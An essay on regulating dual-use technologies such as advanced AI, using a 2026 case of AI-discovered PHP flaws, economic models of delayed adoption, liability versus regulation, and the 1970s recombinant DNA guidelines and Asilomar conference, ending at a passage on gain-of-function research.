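# Regulating technologies too useful to ban and too dangerous to leave alone, from genetic engineering to advanced AI

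## Why some technologies are neither banned nor left alone

Governments rarely ban useful technologies outright or leave dangerous ones alone. Nuclear power, new medicines and genetically modified crops are all subject to rules meant to limit the harm while keeping most of the benefit. Similar rules apply to large banks, whose failures can spread much as technical faults do. In the 2020s legislators began to write such rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An episode from October 2026, in which AI models helped uncover two flaws in the software behind most websites, illustrates most of the reasons these rules are hard to write.

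### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Volunteers maintain PHP, a free programming language that web servers use to assemble the pages they send to visitors. Roughly three quarters of the websites whose language the tracker W3Techs can identify use PHP, according to AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026). On October 21 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a vulnerable server without a password.

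Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit of PHP's source code that OpenAI paid for. Wiz, a security company owned by Google's parent, independently found both flaws some weeks later, using its own AI research tool, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Researchers had noticed several of PHP's weak spots in 2024, but nobody fixed them because the researchers could not find a way to exploit them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). In 2026 Calif used AI to build successful attacks. Michael Leland of the security firm Island told Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, that defenders had always relied on the gap between a vulnerable program and an exploitable one to give them time, and that this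 gap was closing fast.

Publishing the fix also created a danger, because anyone could compare the old and new code and, with an AI model's help, find the flaw. AsiaOne quotes Costin Raiu, co-founder of the security firm TLP:Black, who expected the "mass compromise of every vulnerable web server on the internet". Government agencies in Europe took sites offline as a precaution. Of 2.6 million hosts in data from the firm Censys, about 1.5 million reported a PHP version that had no fix.

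Five days later, mass attacks had still not begun. As of October 26, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation. But the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab's decoy servers and sensors had logged more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins, though on a decoy he had deliberately made easy to attack.

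Preparation deserves part of the credit. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of joint work by PHP's maintainers, researchers and security companies before the announcement, and Whittaker says the plan was to get fixes to the largest hosting companies before the public release. Whittaker also credits luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. The secrecy was imperfect, and Amazon detected an attempted attack on one of its decoys on October 17, four days before disclosure. On December 3, Irei (2026) still asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted.

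People who fear too little control of AI can point to that early attempt, and to Calif's remark that it had used only generally available models, which attackers could also use. Those who fear too much control can reply that defenders found the flaw first, and that a ban on models with this skill would have left a flaw more than a decade old for someone else to find. Both groups have their facts right, but this is a single case and we don't know how typical it is. If the flaw had been easier to exploit, the outcome might have been very different.

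### Why a ban is hard

A dual-use technology is one whose same knowledge or equipment serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The PHP audits are a pure case, because a model finds a hole by the same steps whether its user means to close it or climb through it. The case also involved systemic risk, the risk that one failure spreads through a whole system, such as an economy. Millions of sites shared one piece of software and therefore one weakness. (The European Union's AI Act gives the term a legal definition of its own.)

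The most obvious obstacle to banning such a technology is its large benefits, since a ban harms everyone who would have gained from it. Once many people and firms have built their work around the technology, they also form what *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes as constituencies with an interest in keeping it. If one country forbids the technology, rivals abroad may carry on with it. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, cites evidence that American software firms lost market share to foreign competitors because of US limits on exporting encryption. Finally, governments cannot withdraw knowledge once it is out, because they cannot make people forget a published method or recall every copy of a file.

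Some bans have held reasonably well, but they tend to prohibit particular uses of a technology. States prohibit the development of biological weapons, for example, while their laboratories continue biological research. A similar ban for AI would forbid uses such as attacking other people's servers, which is already illegal in most countries. That would still leave open what to do about AI as a general tool.

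Most proposals focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Developers add misuse protections to these models, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that keep a model from helping with harmful tasks. Because nobody can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do, lawmakers often rely on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of word fragments in its training text. A model with 100 billion adjustable values and 10 trillion word fragments would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This measure is useful to regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger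 because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute.

### Acting early or acting late

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) described a problem of timing called the "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but cannot foresee its effects on society. By the time they see the effects, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised people to stop hoping for better forecasts and to prefer choices they can later reverse.

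Vermeer finds the pattern in the history of the Internet. The Domain Name System translates website names into numerical addresses. Early engineers could have designed it in a way that might have made censorship harder for authoritarian governments, but few people were thinking about that when the change would have been easy. The US government had paid for much of the Internet's early development, but it deliberately handed control of the technology's standards and development to private organisations. That choice later worked against it when the Internet Engineering Task Force, a private body that develops the network's standards, refused its request to alter protocols so that officials could lawfully gain access to communications. Vermeer concludes that people with other perspectives might have foreseen other risks, but not that firmer government control would have been better.

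AI fits the dilemma awkwardly because a single law may have to deal with both early-stage and late-stage problems. Businesses already use today's models routinely, which makes them harder to control, while the abilities of the next generation are still unknown. Taken literally, the dilemma is also too stark, since knowledge and control both come in degrees, and a legislature can create powers early and decide later how far to use them.

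The best-known advice for the early stage is the precautionary principle. In its weak form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people object to this, partly because it leaves open how much anyone should do. The strong form requires whoever proposes a risky activity to show first that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form, applied consistently, forbids every course of action, because refusing a technology carries risks too. An official who had kept AI models away from PHP's code until somebody proved them harmless would also have left the flaws in place. Defenders can answer that they want the strong form only for irreversible harms.

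Permissionless innovation, a phrase the policy analyst Adam Thierer helped popularise, is the opposite default. People may develop and sell new things without asking first, and those who want a restriction must show the harm. Courts, competitors and later legislation deal with problems as they arise. The Internet is the favourite example, and Vermeer lends it some support: the US government funded the research and was an early customer, left the design to researchers and companies, and in 1995 stopped funding the backbone network, which passed into private hands. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether the first serious accident would be small enough to learn from. It usually was with websites, but the camps disagree about whether it would be with AI.

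Whichever default it starts from, a regulator can err by approving a harmful product or refusing a beneficial one. Suppose officials estimate the probability *p* that a product is harmful, the loss *H* from approving a harmful product, and the benefit *B* lost by refusing a safe one. Approval has the lower expected loss when *pH* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm would be nine times the benefit, officials should approve the product if the chance of harm is below 10 per cent. If the harm would be 999 times the benefit, the threshold falls to one in a thousand. Strong precaution amounts to treating *H* as unlimited, while permissionless innovation amounts to assuming that *H* is modest or that somebody will repair the damage. This calculation leaves out the option of waiting to learn more, which economists' formal models of caution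 include.

### The instruments between a ban and no rule

Regulators can do more than approve or refuse a technology. Their tools differ in when they apply and in how much officials need to know for them to work.

| Instrument | Stage at which it acts | What the regulator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium: a temporary halt while rules or knowledge develop | Research, development | Which activity to halt, and what finding would end the halt |
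| Licensing: nobody may carry on the activity until an authority permits it | Development, use | Who is active, and what a safe operator looks like |
| Approval before sale: the maker must first satisfy an authority about the product | Release | Whether tests predict benefit and harm in real use |
| Containment tiers: stricter precautions for more dangerous work | Research, development | How to rank the dangers before the work begins |
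| Liability and insurance: whoever causes harm pays, or an insurer does | Use, after the harm | Little in advance; a court must later trace the cause |
| Disclosure: developers must report or publish certain facts | Any, mostly release and use | Which facts matter, and how to spot a false report |
| Audit: an outsider inspects the work | Development to use | What to measure, and where to look |
| Export control: sellers need permission to supply foreigners | Release across a border | Which goods matter, who the buyers are, and whether others sell the same |
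| Designation: an official finding that a firm or model is important enough to carry extra duties | Mostly release and use | A measurable sign of importance, such as size or training compute |

The right-hand columns show Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is easiest to control before its dangers are known. Containment tiers apply early, so someone has to rank dangers that nobody has yet seen. Liability requires those who cause harm to pay for it. Because courts enforce it after the event, it requires the least foresight from officials, but it deters poorly when the damage could exceed everything the company owns or when victims cannot show where it came from. Disclosure and audit prevent little by themselves, but officials can use them to gather the knowledge that the other instruments require, which may be the best argument for starting with them.

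Some arrangements work like rules without being formal ones. Under de facto licensing, developers wait for the government's agreement even though no law requires it. Companies could also try to pace AI by agreement among themselves, deliberately limiting how fast its capability grows without stopping development. In the United States, it also matters who gets to decide, because Congress can override a state's rule through preemption, whatever the rule's merits.

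### How far precedents can guide AI policy

Most of the evidence on how these instruments perform comes from past technologies, so the choice of precedent matters a great deal. Vermeer examined nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, chiefly because influential people were already citing them as precedents. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

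The study's most useful idea is its distinction between physical and non-physical assets. Inspectors can count, locate and seize a physical asset such as enriched uranium. A non-physical asset, such as an encryption method, can be shared very easily, and the first owner still has it. Vermeer holds that non-physical assets are far harder to govern, and that effective regimes have mostly focused on physical ones. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s; only ten have ever acquired them, and South Africa gave its arsenal up. Nuclear safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use, require material that can be counted. Controls on encryption probably slowed its spread, but determined users still obtained it.

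Physical control may not explain all of the nuclear record, since alliances and expense are also possible causes. In the 1970s, genetic engineering researchers kept to a voluntary pause on certain experiments with little more than a shared norm to bind them. This suggests that even without physical control, people can govern knowledge while they agree about it.

AI has both physical assets, the chips and data centres, and non-physical ones, the training methods and the finished model, which is a file. Vermeer therefore matches precedents to types of AI. Systems that pose grave risks and require large, observable resources might suit international governance like that for nuclear technology, while low-risk systems might suit light regulation like the Internet's. For AI that is both dangerous and widely accessible, Vermeer looks to genetic engineering as a precedent and urges caution about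 copying the encryption controls. This approach is sensible, but it assumes that officials can tell the types apart and that a system will stay the same type. An ability that takes a data centre to produce this year may run on much cheaper equipment a few years later.

Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, wanted a less intuitive way of choosing. Working at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they scored US federal agencies on five measures:

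- how many restrictive terms an agency's regulations contain
- what share of its staff hold doctorates
- how heavily it has fined companies now in the S&P 500 index of large American firms
- how often its rules mention risk assessment
- how often its rules mention the assessment of uncertainty

The Environmental Protection Agency ranked first, with a score of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, came next with 0.54, and the average was 0.03. Several other financial regulators ranked near the top, as did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the office that oversees commercial space launches.

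Anderson-Samways and colleagues present the result as a list of cases worth studying and say that it endorses no agency's approach. Their caution is warranted, because counting words in regulations is a crude way to find out what an agency does. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, ranked last on assessing uncertainty, although it spends much of its time deciding about medicines on incomplete evidence. The team also had to drop a sixth measure, attention to unlikely but catastrophic events, because the data were not valid. That measure would have been the most relevant to the worst fears about AI. The search covered only American agencies and was designed to pick out high scorers, so it is little help in learning from light rules or from rules that failed.

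## What economic theory says about slowing a risky technology

Most regulators can delay a decision as well as approve or refuse a technology, so they have more to consider than the risks of wrongful approval and wrongful refusal. Economists have worked out when delay is the best of the three options. Related models deal with how fast to adopt a risky technology and how much risk is worth taking for faster growth.

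### The value of waiting

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions that can't be undone, such as building on wild land. They showed that if people will know more later, keeping the choice open has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, it arises only where the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and waiting allows people to learn more, so there is nothing to gain from a delay that brings no information.

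Suppose a new technology would bring benefits worth 10 in a first period. In the second period, it has an 80 per cent chance of proving harmless and bringing another 100, and a 20 per cent chance of proving harmful and causing a loss of 200. Once adopted, it cannot be withdrawn. Adopting it immediately has an expected value of 10 + (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 200) = 50. Adopting it one period later is worth 40 and refusing it is worth nothing, so an analyst who looked only at averages would approve it immediately.

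Now suppose that research will reveal by the start of the second period whether the technology is harmful. A government that waits will adopt it only if it is harmless, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines the option value as follows, where E stands for the expected value of a second-period payoff:

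E[max(adopt, refrain)] − max(E[adopt], E[refrain])

Here that is 80 − 40 = 40. Waiting also gives up the first period's benefit of 10, so the government's net gain from waiting is 30. This result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, because the calculation uses plain averages.

If the first period's benefit had been more than 40, immediate adoption would still have been right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never claimed irreversible actions were always wrong. Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where postponing controls avoids unrecoverable spending but lets warming build up. Patients can also die while a useful medicine awaits approval. Few studies estimate how large option value is in practice. The OECD describes one by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty justified conserving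 more forest in Costa Rica but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

### When only deployment reveals the harm

In the example, information arrived while the technology was unused. Suppose instead that the harm shows up only once the technology is in use. A government that waits then learns nothing and faces the same gamble a period later, when it is worth 40. Adopting at once is worth 50, so the government does better not to wait.

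A trial may do better still. If using the technology in a tenth of the economy were certain to reveal any harm, the expected value would be 1 + 80 − 4 = 77, almost as good as free information. (The 1 is a tenth of the first period's benefit, and the 4 is a tenth of the expected damage, since the trial itself cannot be undone.) But a small trial can miss the harm. If the chance of detecting it equals the share of the economy using the technology, a trial in one tenth is worth less than 45, and the best share is about five eighths, worth about 56.

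Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes that last assumption about AI. Let *b* be the benefit of full adoption in each of two periods, *d* the damage in each period if AI is harmful (larger than *b*), *p* the probability that it is harmful, and β the weight people give to the second period. If regulators can withdraw AI once they detect harm, full adoption at once is worthwhile when *b* − *pd* + β(1 − *p*)*b* is positive, or equivalently when

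*p* < (1 + β)*b* / (*d* + β*b*)

(The January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the step before it implies a plus sign.) If the damage is four times the benefit and β = 0.9, a regulator who ignored learning would refuse AI when the chance of harm exceeded 25 per cent, while one who counted the value of learning would accept a chance of up to 39 per cent.

When adoption is irreversible, Gans's advice depends on the regulator's initial beliefs. An optimist who would otherwise allow adoption everywhere should limit it somewhat, while a pessimist who would otherwise refuse should permit a little to learn whether the technology is harmful, unless the chance of harm is very high. If laboratories can discover the harm without any release, regulators don't need to hurry adoption in order to learn, and irreversibility is again a reason to delay.

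Fisher and Hanemann drew much the same distinction in 1985, in a dispute about developing land. An oil company learns whether a seabed holds oil only by drilling, but biologists can study how drilling would affect wildlife without anyone drilling. Fisher and Hanemann thought people could usually learn about environmental harm in the second way. AI seems to involve both kinds of learning. Testers can check before release whether a model writes working attack code, but they cannot find out in a laboratory how a generation of students will learn with it, and Gans himself uses schools as an example. So the case for delay looks stronger for misuse that testers can measure than for slow social effects. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a commentary in Project Syndicate, recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. This is sound advice if the experiments are informative and people can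 recover from the first harm.

### How fast to adopt

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy with many sectors should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster, such as generative AI. The two-period examples offer little guidance on this question. In their model, if the new technology's harmful uses come to light, in what they call a disaster, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

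In this model people learn simply from the passage of time, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. If *p* is the probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if there is one to come, then *p* falls by λ*p*(1 − *p*) each year without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman start *p* at 20 per cent and set λ at 5 per cent, so *p* would be about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years and about 3 per cent after 40.

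A sector should switch when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology. With both technologies equally suited to every sector, the rule is

Q_N − Q_O > *p*λη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are a sector's output with the new and the old technology, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of those outputs. D is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. Over time, the gain on the left grows and *p* on the right shrinks, so sectors switch one after another, starting with those where D is smallest.

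For illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman let D range from 1 to 5, set η at one half, and assume 2 per cent growth for the old technology and a discount rate of 4 per cent. The best path then takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

Surprisingly, faster progress calls for slower adoption, for two reasons. A more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. And when output grows almost as fast as people discount the future, most of the value lies far ahead, so a few years' delay sacrifices little of it. The second reason appears in the formula, where the permanent loss is divided by ρ − g_N, the discount rate minus the growth rate. This is 1.4 per cent in the slower case and 0.2 per cent in the faster one, so the same damage counts seven times as much in the faster case. The effect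 takes time to appear. With these numbers, the first sector switches after about 9 years in the faster case and about 18 in the slower one, and adoption in the faster case does not fall behind until shortly after year 20.

The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on a growth rate set just below the discount rate, and the model does not allow growth above the discount rate. The result also requires large damage, because faster growth speeds up adoption when the damage is smaller than the new technology's output. Gans's objection also applies, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same pace whether or not anyone uses the technology. They call the paper a first attempt and note that if rules could prevent misuse, faster adoption might be best.

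The paper's conclusion about private firms depends less on these numbers. Firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. For example, a social media platform might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. If a firm bears only F of the damage D, a tax of *p*λη(D − F)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) would make it account for the rest.

The tax has to differ between sectors. A uniform tax delays everyone but leaves the order of adoption unchanged, and the firms that risk the least themselves may be in sectors where the technology could do society the most harm. If officials cannot set a separate tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest leaving low-damage sectors free and keeping the technology out of the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen. Officials would still need a rough idea of which sectors are dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable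 to expect, and point to the European Union's list of high-risk uses of AI.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Acemoglu and Lensman measure a disaster in lost output. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers one that leaves nobody alive to produce anything. In Jones's simpler model, each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by a fraction *g* and kills everyone with probability δ. Another year is worthwhile as long as the expected loss of life is smaller than the gain in consumption, so society should stop when

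v(c*) = *g*/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life for people who consume c, measured in years of consumption, and c* is the level of consumption at which to stop. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6 today.

Jones sets *g* at 10 per cent and tries 1 and 2 per cent for δ, which the paper calls "completely made up". At 1 per cent, *g*/δ is 10, so AI should run until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its worth as people grow richer.

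If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and v rises only with the logarithm of consumption. Consumption must then grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, so the formula implies running AI for 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. In this case v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, and v reaches 10 when c is only 1.57. AI should then run for four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If γ is 3, it should run for 2.4 years, at a risk of 2 per cent. If δ is 2 per cent, *g*/δ is 5, which is below today's v, and society should not start at all for any of these values of γ.

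In a richer version of the model, the danger comes only once, when society adopts AI, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite at once, an extreme case Jones calls a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

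| Curvature of utility (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Singularity | Singularity, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little more risk than 10 per cent growth does, because people are already fairly close to the most wellbeing that consumption can give them. Longer lives justify far more risk, because people would be risking life to gain more of it. The gap between these results widens when the future is discounted less. In that case, with the same values of γ and a singularity that makes consumption infinite, the acceptable risk falls to about 3 per cent or less if AI does nothing for health, and rises above 90 per cent if AI halves the death rate.

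Few people would accept a 90 per cent chance of extinction on any terms, so there is reason to distrust the method at its extremes. Such results may arise because, as Jones points out, the models treat a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, while many people think extinction is worse. The models also leave out safety research that could lower the risk while society waits. They may be more useful for explaining why people disagree. Someone poor, for whom extra consumption still matters a great deal, has more reason to gamble on growth than someone rich, even if both believe the same things about AI.

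### Courts or regulators

Taxes and adoption schedules require officials to estimate harm in advance, while liability lets courts assess it after it occurs. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better.

Whether liability or regulation controls a risk better depends on four factors. The first is knowledge. A company that understands its product better than officials do will choose better precautions if it expects to pay for the harm than if officials choose for it. Officials may know more when understanding the danger takes expensive research. The second factor, administrative cost, tends to favour liability, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit safe firms as well as dangerous ones. The other two factors favour regulation, because the company may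 be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, and it may never be sued.

Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets sells a product that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, and a precaution that removes the danger costs $300,000 a year, so society would want the firm to take it. But the firm can lose no more than its $50 million, so its own expected loss is only $50,000 a year and it will skip the precaution. A firm rich enough to pay the whole $1 billion would take the precaution if it were sure to be held liable. If victims could prove the cause only one time in five, its expected loss would fall to $200,000 a year, and it would skip the precaution too. Compulsory insurance helps when a firm has too few assets to pay for the harm, but only as far as insurers will sell the cover, and it does nothing when victims can't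 prove the cause.

AI developers know their models far better than governments do, which favours liability. Courts can also require more care than is customary in an industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court found a breach of duty because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo lost. By that reasoning, a court could give weight to a voluntary AI safety standard.

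Liability may work less well for the worst harms. Kierans and colleagues argue that damage from advanced AI, like damage from a nuclear accident, could exceed what the whole industry could pay (US law caps what nuclear operators owe). Harm that passes through many users and machines may also be hard to trace. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, nevertheless finds that liability does better than advance restrictions in many scenarios, depending on how large the possible harm is compared with the benefits. The two can be combined, so that regulation requires minimum precautions against harms a firm could never pay for, and liability gives the firm a reason to do more where it knows more than the regulator.

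### What regulation costs in innovation

So far the costs of regulation have been assumptions in a model. Measuring them is difficult because heavily regulated countries and industries differ from others in many ways. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen get round this in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* by studying French rules that take effect when a firm has 50 employees. The firm must then set up a works council with a minimum budget, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. A firm with 49 employees therefore has a reason not to grow. ITIF (2021), an American think tank, reports that a 2019 draft of the study covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007.

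Aghion and colleagues found that the share of firms that innovate, as measured by patents, drops sharply just below the threshold of 50 employees. Since firms of different sizes might differ for other reasons, they also studied how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports rose for reasons outside their control. Firms normally respond to a bigger market by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. The team fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. They put the welfare loss at 2.2 per cent of consumption or more.

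The evidence for the drop near the threshold is solid, but the national totals depend more heavily on the model. The losses were confined to incremental patents, perhaps because a firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants an invention big enough to make crossing worthwhile. Earlier research on labour law is mixed, and some studies of American states found that stronger job protection increased innovation. The threshold finding may be the most transferable to AI, because a law that applies above a certain amount of training compute gives developers a similar reason to stay just below it.

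The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the law, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Because many of the apps that disappeared may have had few users, they also estimated a model of demand and entry. They concluded that the law cuts both app use and the value people get from apps by about a third in the long run. The evidence rests largely on timing because the law reached almost the whole store at once, so other changes in the same months could explain part of the fall.

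Neither study measures the harm avoided. Aghion and colleagues did not count the injuries that safety committees prevented, and Janssen and colleagues did not put a value on privacy. The studies therefore show roughly what the rules cost, but not whether the benefits justified that cost.

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* that societies don't have to trade innovation against regulation. Their best example is aviation. In 1959, airline passengers in the United States and Canada faced a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash each time they took off. Under steadily stricter rules, the risk in the United States and Europe has fallen to about 1 in 29 million, and public confidence has grown. Kierans and colleagues add that strict documentation of aircraft software helped innovation by making it clearer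 who would be liable for what.

Better engines, radar and weather forecasts presumably saved many of those lives too, and nobody can rerun history without the regulators to measure their effect. Eguiluz and colleagues also define innovation as responsible innovation, which assumes part of their conclusion. But the point about confidence is sound. People will not board aircraft they think likely to crash, so a rule that makes flying safer can enlarge the market for new aircraft. The French duties depended on a firm's size, whatever it made, so they could hardly have attracted customers in this way.

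## Genetic engineering and research on dangerous pathogens

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. They expected it to be very useful, but nobody knew how dangerous it was. They chose to wait, much as the theory of option value recommends when research can reveal a harm before anyone suffers it.

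### The moratorium and Asilomar

The biochemist Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues worried that dangerous bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics, or that harmless ones might pick up genes that cause cancer. The work needed only benchtop equipment, and many of the laboratories were in the middle of cities. In July 1974 Berg's group published a letter in three leading journals asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. Most researchers complied, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology.

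In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that the most dangerous experiments should stay on hold and that the rest could go ahead under precautions matched to their risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, based its June 1976 guidelines on that agreement.

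### How the tiers worked

NIH began by prohibiting a short list of experiments, such as releasing engineered organisms into the environment. For other experiments, researchers first estimated the hazard, mainly from the source of the DNA. DNA from primates ranked high because it was the most likely to carry viruses that infect people.

The estimated hazard of an experiment determined the physical and biological containment it required. Physical containment had four levels. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with good working practices, P2 added restricted access, P3 added safety cabinets and inward airflow, and P4 was a sealed facility with airlocks and showers. Biological containment relied on the bacterium that received the DNA. EK1 meant K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that already survived poorly outside the laboratory. EK2 meant a strain so weakened that laboratory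 tests indicated fewer than one cell in 100 million would survive in natural conditions. EK3 meant a strain that had passed further tests in animals or people.

| Source of the DNA put into *E. coli* | Containment required in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Most plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
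| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

The last row shows that a researcher could make up for a less secure building with a weaker bacterium. A committee at each institution checked the arrangements, and NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules. This system didn't need a new law or a corps of inspectors.

NIH then relaxed the rules as evidence came in. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic strain. NIH scientists also tested one of the original fears by putting DNA from a mouse virus into weakened bacteria. The bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. NIH lowered many of the required containment levels in 1978 and again in 1980, and by 1982 most routine experiments no longer needed its approval. The physical containment levels became today's biosafety levels 1 to 4.

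No epidemic has come from this work, but that is weak evidence that the guidelines worked, since the later tests suggest that most of the experiments were never very dangerous. The guidelines did hinder some research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to work with the human insulin gene had to fly to a high-containment laboratory in England, where the experiment failed. The California company Genentech produced human insulin first, using DNA it had made chemically, which the strictest rules did not cover. Human insulin reached American patients in 1982, so the rules probably did not delay it by much.

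### Who was left out

The most common criticism of Asilomar is that scientists were judging their own work. On the evening NIH announced its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology should do recombinant DNA research there. A board of residents then met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. The city's ordinance of February 1977 went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring a local biohazards committee and regular inspections.

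Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. *Issues in Science and Technology* gives public participation much of the credit, because it built trust. Two of the world's best research universities must have helped too, but the ordinance clearly did not drive the industry away. Defenders of Asilomar can add that only specialists could have rated the hazards in 1975, and that the government soon gave non-scientists more seats on the committee advising NIH.

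The largest gap in the rules was their coverage of private companies, because a grant condition binds only those who take the grant. Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to industry and passed none. Many companies promised to comply anyway, and local laws like Cambridge's covered some of the others.

The organisers also kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. A meeting of a few days could hardly have settled either issue, and the narrow agenda is probably one reason the participants agreed on anything. But the Soviet Union was then expanding a secret biological weapons programme, in breach of a treaty it had signed in 1972, and rules tied to American grants could not restrain it. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later made the opposite complaint, that scientists had burdened themselves with rules over an imaginary danger.

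### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties. The controversial kind makes a pathogen more transmissible or deadlier, usually to learn which natural strains to watch for or to prepare vaccines. In 2011, two teams announced that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped this work for about a year, and the government issued new rules as they resumed (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*).

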